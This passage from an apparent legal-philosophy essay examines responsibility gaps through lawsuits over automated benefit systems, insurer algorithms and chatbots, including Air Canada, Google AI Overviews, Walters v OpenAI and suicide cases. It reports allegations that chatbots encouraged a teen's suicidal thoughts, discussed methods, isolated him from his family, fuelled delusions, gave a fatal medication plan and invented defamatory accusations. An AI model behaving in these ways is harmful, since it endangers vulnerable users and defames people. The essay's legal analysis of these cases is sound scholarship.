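Some of the victims sued the agency. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could claim damages for a violation of due process, which here means a fair chance to answer an accusation before the state takes their money. The court had never before clearly allowed damages for breaches of the state constitution. Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote that if the state violates constitutional rights, "it is liable for the harm it causes", as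 quoted in the Associated Press' *state can be sued over fraud accusations* (2022).

About 40,000 people could sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). In October 2022 Michigan agreed to settle for $20 million, or $500 each if all of them had shared it equally. The case settled before trial, so no court there decided whether anyone at the agency had been careless.

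In the other lawsuit, *Cahoo*, the plaintiffs sued 19 named people and three companies that had worked on the system: SAS Institute, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions. The district court dismissed the claims against FAST and CSG because it found that they weren't responsible for the agency's unconstitutional policies or forms. It was ready to let a jury decide the claims against two of the agency's leaders, Sharon Moffett-Massey and Stephen Geskey.

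The two leaders appealed, claiming qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right already clearly established in law. In June 2023 a divided appeals court sharply criticised the state's use of MiDAS but ruled that the leaders should not have to face a jury (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*).

MiDAS is a poor candidate for a true responsibility gap, even though no individual paid damages. Somebody chose to treat an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud, and anyone could have foreseen that honest people would miss one. MiDAS also followed rules that people had written, so Matthias's argument about learning machines doesn't apply to it.

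### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people at home. Until 2016 a nurse assessed each person and used her own judgment to set the hours. The state then handed that decision to an algorithm. An assessor asked more than 280 questions, and the program used about 60 of the answers to put the person into a category with a fixed number of hours. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32.

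Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer who represented people in her position, began keeping a list of absurdities. For a question about foot problems, an assessor had recorded that a client had none because the client's foot had been amputated.

More serious errors came to light during the litigation. The company that built the software had used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which led to incorrect results for hundreds of people, most of whom got too few hours. The company's president told Lecher that the cerebral palsy error was the company's own, but that as far as the company knew, it had been handling diabetes correctly. Without the lawsuit these mistakes might have stayed hidden, because a client who saw only the number of hours could not have spotted them.

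The courts ruled against Arkansas for giving inadequate notice, not for the errors in its code. A federal judge found in 2016 that the state's letters gave people too little information to contest the cuts. In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, struck down the system because officials had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. The plaintiffs had asked for their hours of care back rather than damages, so nobody had to work out how much of the harm was due to the state and how much to the company.

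Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities, and many budgets fell sharply. When families asked why, officials refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, but a court ordered them to hand it over. It was a spreadsheet, according to Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union, who represented the families. The state had built it from past records but had thrown out about two-thirds of them because they contained errors or made no sense.

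Judge Lynn Winmill ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* in March 2016 that the formula was too unreliable to be a fair basis for cutting anyone's care, and that the state had to give people enough information to challenge their budgets. The state agreed to replace the formula in a settlement the following year.

The Idaho case is the better test of the responsibility-gap thesis because nobody chose the formula's weights one by one. They came from data, as in a learning system, though the formula did not change itself afterwards. The fault was still easy to find once the families' experts could see the spreadsheet. Whoever discarded most of the records knew, or should have known, that the rest might not represent the people whose care depended on them. The court did not name that person and did not need to.

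### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. They cover rehabilitation after a hospital stay, often in a nursing facility, but the insurer can stop paying partway through. The patient must then leave, pay for the remaining care themselves, or appeal.

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), the disputed program, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with a database of about six million others. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020.

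Lokken's estate and other customers sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates in place of doctors' judgment and threatened to fire staff who departed from them. They also allege that the company knew the denials were unreliable because about 90% of those appealed were reversed. Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected number of days.

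Many news stories have wrongly reported that last figure as a "90% error rate" for the algorithm. By the plaintiffs' own account, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. That is two appeals for every 1,000 denials, and they are weak evidence about the other 998, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Reversals are also common across the industry. Potter reports that patients of all Medicare Advantage insurers appealed about 12% of refusals to authorise care in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. The 90% figure is better evidence of what UnitedHealth knew, because a company that keeps losing appeals has a reason to check the denials that nobody contests.

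In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim decided which claims could go ahead. Medicare patients must complete a four-stage appeal before they go to court, and none of the plaintiffs had. But they alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that got close to the final stage, so that no case ever became ready for a judge. Tunheim had to assume at that point in the case that the allegations were true, and in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) he excused the plaintiffs from completing the appeals.

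The judge then dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims, including one for negligence, because federal Medicare law overrides state law on how these plans operate. The remaining two rest on the insurance contract, which stated that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth followed the contract, so a court could rule for the plaintiffs without deciding whether nH Predict worked well or whether releasing it was careless.

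In March 2026 a magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what it was for and whether its makers meant it to replace physicians. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) also requires the company to identify the people who developed nH Predict and the members of its internal AI review board. But the company can withhold the source code, the data and the rules, because Elkins did not think them relevant to a claim about a broken promise. The lawsuit may well reveal who wanted the program and why, but still leave outsiders unable to measure how often it was wrong.

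Elkins also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth brought its own staff and targets as well as its software, so the algorithm may not be the main cause.

No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth did what the plaintiffs allege. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, the company denies all liability and says that the customers should not be able to sue as a group. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the customers' lawyers until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to approve a class action, and required the case to be ready for trial around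 December 6, 2027. Those dates may be postponed, because Elkins has since told both sides to propose extensions, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

Humana, which used the same program, faces a similar lawsuit in Kentucky. In August 2025 a judge there dismissed part of it and let the rest proceed. Tunheim had thought the Minnesota claims really arose from denials of care, but the Kentucky judge read the contract claims as complaints about paying premiums for an individual assessment and not getting one. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), the proposed class for those claims includes everyone who bought the plan, even people who never asked for care. A customer could therefore in principle win money over nH Predict even if the program never harmed her.

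### Cigna's bulk denials

The lawsuit against Cigna concerns a simpler program, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), which checks whether Cigna accepts the billed treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If not, the claim goes into a batch for a doctor to reject. Customers in California sued in July 2023, alleging that Cigna had rejected hundreds of thousands of claims this way, although state law required it to examine each one. Potter reports that they also alleged doctors signed about one denial a second.

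Cigna has replied that PxDx is a basic sorting tool, not AI, and that it doesn't stop anyone from getting care because it runs after treatment. The second point is true but incomplete, because the patient may still have to pay for the treatment.

In 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected some of the claims and let the plaintiffs rewrite their complaint, according to Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the two sides had agreed to ask for a schedule under which arguments over a class action would run from October 29, 2026 to March 2027. *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) also mentions a trial date of November 30, 2027, and a parallel case in Connecticut. There is no finding yet that Cigna broke the law.

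### The reply that a human decided

UnitedHealth's main defence is that doctors make the decisions. Its lawyers told the court that they "strongly deny" that AI replaces clinicians, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Motions Hearing* (2024). UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the process in more detail. About 2,000 care coordinators, apparently mostly nurses and therapists, deal with patients and facilities. They can approve care but can't deny it. If a coordinator is unsure, one of about 122 physicians reviews the patient's records and applies Medicare's criteria. By this account, nH Predict is only a "care support tool" that helps people plan.

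UnitedHealth's defence, like Tesla's, is not the one Matthias expected, because the company says that humans were in control all along. If that is true, there is no responsibility gap, because a physician who wrongly ended a patient's care would be answerable in the usual way.

If it is false, someone is still to blame. Suppose the plaintiffs prove that managers set the 1% target and punished staff who missed it. The physicians who signed the denials would then have had little freedom to refuse, and blaming them would shield the managers. The physicians would be what Elish calls moral crumple zones, although a doctor who signs a denial she hasn't read still bears some blame.

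The defence therefore depends on how real the review was. A physician makes her own decision if she can see the records, isn't penalised for disagreeing and has time to read each case, which she can't meaningfully do when signing one a second. Michigan's figures suggest that involving a person isn't enough by itself, since staff had a part in thousands of the state's false findings.

A true gap would require a third version of events, in which a physician reads everything carefully and agrees with a reasonable estimate, but the patient goes home and gets worse. Some of the denials may have been like this. But doctors misjudged recoveries long before nH Predict, and by Königs's standard a blameless misjudgment counts as a gap only if it was blameless because of the machine.

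### Why courts can do without a culprit

In each of these cases the court asked whether an institution had kept to a procedure.

| System | Duty in dispute | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS (Michigan) | To give people notice and a hearing before taking their money | $20 million settlement; claims against the agency's leaders failed |
| Home-care algorithm (Arkansas) | To explain cuts and to notify the public of the new rule | Struck down in 2018 |
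| Budget formula (Idaho) | To use a reliable formula and to explain the result | Struck down in 2016, then a settlement |
| nH Predict (UnitedHealth) | To have clinical staff and physicians decide, as the contract stated | No ruling on whether UnitedHealth broke the contract |
| PxDx (Cigna) | To examine each claim individually | No ruling on whether Cigna broke the law |

This approach largely defeats Matthias's argument as it applies to legal liability. Even if nobody controls what a learning machine does, an agency fully controls whether it sends a clear letter, and an insurer can make sure that a doctor reads the file. If the software is too opaque for the agency to explain a benefit cut, that is a reason for a court to rule against the agency.

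The courts mostly don't address the thesis that there is nobody to blame. Duties of notice and explanation deal with what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the public accountability gap. Whether an institution met these duties doesn't settle whether anyone was culpable, since it can break them through an honest misreading of the law, or comply with all of them and still do harm. If Idaho had explained its formula perfectly and given everyone a hearing, the formula could still have cut the care of people with a rare condition that nobody had thought to check. A lawsuit over procedure would then fail, and the judgment would not record whether the officials had been careless or had done all that anyone could reasonably ask. Cases like these are therefore unlikely to reveal any true gaps in this field.

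The evidence from these lawsuits is more useful than the rulings for judging who was to blame. In Michigan, Arkansas and Idaho, it points to people who could have prevented the harm with ordinary checks. Testing the software on a few hundred real files and comparing the results with a careful caseworker's would have been enough.

### Immunity, secrecy and contracts

Several legal rules can protect a party even when its identity is known. Governments, for example, often have immunity from claims for damages. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* explains that the state's Supreme Court held that immunity is no defence to claims under the state constitution, although victims can't get damages if another adequate remedy exists. Few victims elsewhere can count on such a ruling. A few weeks earlier, the US Supreme Court had all but ended similar claims under the federal constitution, according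 to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022).

Qualified immunity protected the two Michigan leaders. Without it, officials who risked ruin over every new policy might never change anything, but it works badly with new technology. The first officials to automate fraud findings are the least likely to have a clear precedent against them, so officials get the most protection when nobody has yet learned how the system fails. A similar argument holds that early accidents may be blameless because there is no standard of care yet, but an official can win immunity even if a reasonable person would have seen the harm coming.

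Private insurers have no such immunity, but the Medicare law had a similar effect in Minnesota when it removed the negligence claim. UnitedHealth has also won permission to add a "filed-rate" defence, based on a rule that generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs, who want part of their premiums back, objected in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the company had waited too long to raise it. If the defence succeeds, UnitedHealth might be found to have broken its promise but owe much less.

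Before a lawsuit begins, trade secrecy keeps people from finding out that there is anything to sue over. Families in Idaho needed a court order to see a spreadsheet. Humana's customers say that its staff refused to give them their nH Predict reports. When secrecy succeeds, evidence is missing, and a company that built an opaque system and then withheld the records should not get the benefit of the doubt.

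Contracts divide the work among several parties, and each can say that another is responsible. In Arkansas, academics designed the algorithm, a company coded it and the state applied it. Lecher asked Brant Fries, the professor who led the design, who should explain the algorithm to the people affected. Fries thought that was up to those who used it. But the state's officials had not written the code, and they missed the errors in it.

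Michigan shows how such defences can combine. The contractors escaped liability because the policies were the agency's. The agency's leaders had immunity, and the state settled with public money. Each step is defensible by itself, but together these steps, not the machine's autonomy, are why no court ever ruled on whether a particular person had been careless with the lives of 40,000 people.

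## Court cases over chatbots

Chatbots are much closer to Matthias's learning machines than the systems in most of the benefits and insurance cases. A chatbot learns from enormous amounts of text and composes a new answer each time, and nobody at the company reads the answer before the user does. If learning machines often leave nobody to blame, chatbot cases should show it. Courts have already ruled on several false statements by chatbots that did fairly little harm, but they have not yet decided who was to blame for any of the deaths that families attribute to chatbots.

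### Air Canada

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the chatbot, he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. Employees later told him that the airline did not allow this, as Law360 Canada reported in *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* (2024). Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", according to Business Law Today, but refused to refund the difference in fare.

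Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. The airline argued that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website, and that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024 the tribunal said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024, quoted on Barry Sookman's blog).

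This was the tribunal's wording for an argument that Air Canada had never properly explained. People often retell it as something the airline said, as the security expert Bruce Schneier does in *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). The airline may have meant only that a company isn't liable for everything its agents say, which would also have been a poor argument, but a less unusual one.

The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument because the chatbot was just part of the website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there. According to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*, the tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

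The tribunal found Air Canada negligent, and the airline paid damages. But the case is a weak test of the responsibility-gap thesis, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. It may have been much simpler than ChatGPT, which came out the same month that the customer consulted the airline's chatbot. The airline could also have checked the chatbot's answers against its own fare rules, however the chatbot produced them.

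### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes above the ordinary search results. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview containing the accusation that the publisher lured customers into subscription traps. The overview also linked the publisher to unrelated companies. Its first cited source was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

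The publisher and a related company emailed a complaint to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that address, so their lawyers used an online form. Three weeks later Google asked for more information. A search on February 10 had still produced much the same accusations.

On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts had long treated search engines as only indirectly responsible for the pages they link to, so a search engine had to act only after someone pointed out an obvious violation. But the judgment, LG München I (2026), treated the overview as Google's own statement because it contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

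Google argued that users could check the links and knew they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The judges answered that readers' ability to check a false statement doesn't excuse its author. They added that AI overviews would be much less useful if everybody had to check them.

The judges also noted that the publisher couldn't sue the linked websites over the claims, because those websites had never made them. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, the victim of a less obvious one would have no remedy against anyone. The judges counted this as a reason to hold Google liable. Matthias, by contrast, reasoned that if nobody has enough control, nobody is liable.

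Google also said there was no danger of repetition because its system had since learned to produce a different text. The court found that the publisher still needed an order because Google could not rule out that its algorithms would generate the same accusations again.

None of this makes Google culpable. The court applied a rule that does not depend on fault, and it ordered Google to stop rather than pay damages. But the facts suggest some carelessness after February 2. Google could have compared the overview with its sources without contacting anyone, and the court found that Google hadn't done so even after the complaints.

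Google announced in June that it would appeal, and said that the case concerned only "specific and narrow errors", according to Foo (2026) in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*. There does not appear to be a decision yet. German courts are less united behind the Munich view than Vetrugno (2026) argues in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, which cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as evidence that they are converging on it. In a dispute about perfume trade marks, a Berlin court treated the overviews as ordinary search results, for which Google has only limited liability, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026). Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle the matter when it hears the Hamm case.

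### Why Mark Walters lost

Mark Walters is an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights. In 2023 a journalist named Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and the summary falsely stated that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the group's money. Riehl was suspicious, and within 90 minutes he knew ChatGPT had made up the accusation. Walters sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for defamation.

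A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in Walters's defamation suit in May 2025, without a trial. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the court's reasons in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, because Riehl had seen the warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. It also found that Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was careless, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss.

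The court's second reason answered Walters's argument that OpenAI was negligent to release a program it knew would make false statements. The court said a publisher isn't negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". If it were, nobody could offer a program like ChatGPT, however careful they were. Danaher gives a very similar reply to people who trace all blame back to the release.

*Walters* is best called a case without provable fault or damage. It resembles a true gap because a learning machine made an accusation that nobody had ordered, and the court found nobody at fault. But a true gap requires harm, and the only known reader didn't believe the accusation. On negligence, OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts to prevent such errors as "industry-leading", and Walters never called an expert to dispute this. So the court decided that Walters had failed to prove carelessness,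 which is weaker than deciding that OpenAI had done everything it reasonably should.

A small change to the facts would make the case much harder. Suppose an employer with no experience of chatbots had asked one about a job applicant, believed a similar accusation and hired someone else. The applicant would have suffered a real loss. If OpenAI really had taken every reasonable precaution, the only person left to blame would be the employer, who might have had no reason to doubt the answer.

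That could well be a true gap, but it would depend on the standard of care. Goldman points out that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the standard for its industry, and so will probably always meet it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had the same worry about letting experts decide what counts as reasonable.

The number of errors also matters. Schneier calculates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous overviews every second, based on an error rate of 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. His figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces an overview, but even a small fraction of it would be far more errors than any newspaper prints. A company that can expect this many errors has good reason to improve its checks and its handling of complaints, even if it can't predict who the next victim will be.

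A pending case in Ontario may test this. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued after one of Google's overviews falsely identified him as a sex offender. Unlike Riehl, people who searched for MacIsaac may well have believed what they read.

### California bars one defence

Since January 1, 2026, California has forbidden the argument that the Canadian tribunal attributed to Air Canada. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed somebody may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

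Probably few defendants have ever raised this defence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *AB 316* (2025), called it theoretical and said that it did not appear to have been used in California and probably would not succeed. The law firm Baker Botts, however, says some developers have attempted it.

The industry group TechNet objected that an early draft would prevent companies from arguing about foreseeability or user error, and so would impose something like strict liability. The final text expressly keeps other defences, which resolves much of this complaint. The supermarket whose cleaning robot broke a shopper's hip could still use several of these defences.

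| The supermarket's argument | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The robot chose the shortcut by itself, so the supermarket isn't liable | Barred |
| Nobody could have foreseen that the robot would do this | Allowed |
| The shopper broke her hip before the robot touched her | Allowed |
| The developer was at fault because it supplied a bad sensor | Allowed |

Matthias's argument rests on two conditions for blame, control and knowledge. Under AB 316, defendants can't use the excuse that they didn't control the machine, but they can still argue that they couldn't have known what it would do. According to the committee's analysis, members of the Judiciary Committee at one point expected the bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had "acted unforeseeably". A lawyer can still make that argument under the final text if she talks about foresight and avoids the word "autonomous".

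The law's text does not specify whether it covers harm from before 2026, which could matter in several lawsuits over suicides. Maggy Krell, the assemblywoman who proposed the law, had such deaths in mind when she said that AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide", in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from her office. Families had alleged this, but no court had found it to be true.

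### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024. He had been talking for months to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where they play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that runs the app, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had close ties to them. She alleged that the app had drawn her son into an emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot and lacked basic protections for children.

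In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. At this stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the company had been careless or had caused the death. She ruled that the app could count as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for those about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

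In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The terms are secret, and no jury will decide who was at fault. A few months earlier, Character Technologies had stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Like Cruise's recall of its robotaxis, that change is only weak evidence that the company had been careless before.

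### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT the previous September, partly for help with schoolwork, according to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that ChatGPT later encouraged his suicidal thoughts, discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The Raines allege OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. They later added an allegation of intentional misconduct because they believe OpenAI loosened its rules for such conversations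 in the year before Adam died.

OpenAI denies causing his death. In its formal answer in November 2025, it blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, among other things. It said he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also said he had broken its terms of use, which required under-18s to have a parent's consent and banned users from bypassing its safety measures.

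Tesla said that the danger was obvious, and UnitedHealth said that doctors were in control. OpenAI's defence is closer to the one Matthias expected, because it appeals to what nobody could foresee. But OpenAI argues that the user's behaviour was unforeseeable, rather than ChatGPT's.

In early 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, grouped Raine's case with others against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them all. He paused the cases until that judge was chosen, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). MLex counted 12 cases, while Daily Journal counted 13 in *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). None appears to have reached a verdict.

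### The other lawsuits against OpenAI

Five of the eight cases described in the request to group them are about deaths. The people who died were between 16 and 48 years old, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Other plaintiffs in the group allege that ChatGPT reinforced their delusions or damaged their mental health, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

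Some lawsuits concern violence against others. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. One lawsuit is over whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a separate one, on behalf of his estate, is over whether it contributed to his. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause the estate's lawsuit while the other went ahead, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The decision was about scheduling and did not address fault.

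In Florida, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In California, a woman alleges that ChatGPT fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he used it to harass her. OpenAI had suspended his account, and in April 2026 a judge ordered the company to keep it locked for at least a few weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

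In October 2026 the campaigning law firm Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more chatbot cases, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. That month the parents of a woman with epilepsy also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Altman in June 2026. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits with the same lawyers and many identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. Their complaints mention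 delusions, dangerous medical advice, suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages. Texas filed a similar suit against the company and Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

These are all allegations. Even if the states win, the families may learn less about blame than they would like. A state that sues over misleading claims has to prove that the company misdescribed its product, but may not have to prove that the product killed anyone. Cruise was likewise penalized for what it told regulators, not for how its cars drove.

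### Causation when a person takes their own life

To win damages for negligence, a family must show that the company's carelessness caused the death. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a free act, so they did not consider an earlier wrong to be the legal cause of the death. The main exceptions were for defendants who had brought on the person's mental illness and for those with a duty to look after the person, such as psychiatric hospitals.

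One California precedent seems to help OpenAI. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. The state's Supreme Court ruled that the pastors were not therapists and had no legal duty to refer him to one. OpenAI can argue that a general-purpose chatbot is even less like a therapist than a pastor is.

The Raines have a good reply. The pastors allegedly did too little to prevent a suicide, whereas ChatGPT allegedly made one more likely by discussing methods and discouraging Adam from turning to his parents. A person who does that can be to blame even without a duty to rescue anyone. The jury has to decide whether the conversations went this way and whether Adam would have died without them.

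The second point will be difficult. Adam may have been at serious risk before he ever used ChatGPT, as OpenAI says. ChatGPT also has so many users that some of them will kill themselves in any given week, whatever it does. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million users, that was over a million people a week. This makes it hard for OpenAI to call such conversations unexpected, but a family that shows only that one came before a death hasn't proved much.

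California courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. It need not have been the only factor, and jurors can divide the fault, as they did between Tesla and George McGee. AB 316 permits OpenAI to ask jurors to assign some of the fault to a teenager who died, because the law still allows evidence of other people's fault.

Causation should be simpler in the epilepsy case, if the allegations are true. The woman did not want to die. She followed a medical plan, and her parents allege that the plan killed her. OpenAI might still argue that she should have asked a doctor, but the jury could understand how the advice led to the harm without having to decide what her state of mind was.

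A family's failure to prove causation would not establish a true gap. The company may have been careless in a way that didn't cause the death, or its carelessness may have caused the death in a way nobody can now prove. The second possibility is an evidence gap. Chat logs should make such gaps less common, because they preserve every word exchanged between the user and the chatbot, which is far more than a court usually knows about someone's last months.

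### Products and free speech

Whether a chatbot is a product affects what the families have to prove. If it is, they can rely on strict liability, and otherwise they depend mainly on negligence. European law treats software as a product, but American courts have not settled the question, and Conway's ruling in *Garcia* does not bind the judges in California.

Chatbot companies can cite a 1991 case in which a federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. The case concerned two people who relied on an encyclopedia of wild mushrooms, ate a poisonous one and needed liver transplants. A chatbot's medical advice also consists of ideas in words. But a chatbot writes its answer for one person, who has often just told it their age, medications and symptoms, while the publisher printed the same page for everyone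 and could hardly have known who would act on it.

Conway's distinction between design and ideas lets a family complain that the app had no age check, or that it kept a suicidal user talking for hours, without asking a court to punish an opinion. But the two are hard to separate completely, because a jury will want to see the chatbot's answers before deciding whether the design was dangerous.

The First Amendment raises a similar problem. The widow in the Florida State University case argues that OpenAI cannot use it as a defense, and the court will have to decide. The Munich judges also had to consider free speech, under German law. They gave it little weight because an algorithm produced the overview, which did not express anyone's convictions. That reasoning is in slight tension with their ruling that the overview was Google's own statement, but the two do not quite contradict each other,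 since a company can be responsible for words that nobody in it believes.

OpenAI has also invoked Section 230, a 1996 American law that protects internet companies from liability for what other people publish on their platforms. The law fits chatbots badly because ChatGPT composes new text, so there is often no other author to hold responsible. The same reasoning persuaded the Munich court.

Free speech law and Section 230 can protect a company even when it was careless, as immunity protected the officials in Michigan. If OpenAI wins on either ground, the families will get nothing, and many people will mistakenly take that to mean nobody was responsible. If the company was at fault, the result would be an enforcement gap, but the judgment might never settle whether it was.

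### Did anyone foresee the danger?

The thesis requires harm that careful people could not reasonably have foreseen and prevented, not just a machine whose exact words nobody could predict. OpenAI's own documents are fairly damning on whether the harm could have been foreseen. When it released GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, in March 2023, it published a report on the risks. Its testers had found that an early version could give advice or encouragement for self-harm and produce material useful for planning violence. OpenAI said it had since trained the model to refuse such requests. So it knew about this kind of behaviour two years before Adam Raine died, even if it believed it had reduced the risk.

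The families also cite evidence of what the company knew in particular cases. The Raines allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in. If that is true, the company could have noticed that he was in danger, although a flag does not prove that anyone at the company saw it. The litigation should reveal how many employees saw such flags and what they were supposed to do about them.

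On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about its planned improvements, acknowledging that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. This matters because people in a crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours. The post shows what OpenAI knew in August 2025 but not when it first found out. OpenAI would be hard to defend if staff knew before April and did little, but the case for negligence would be weaker if they discovered the problem only while investigating these deaths.

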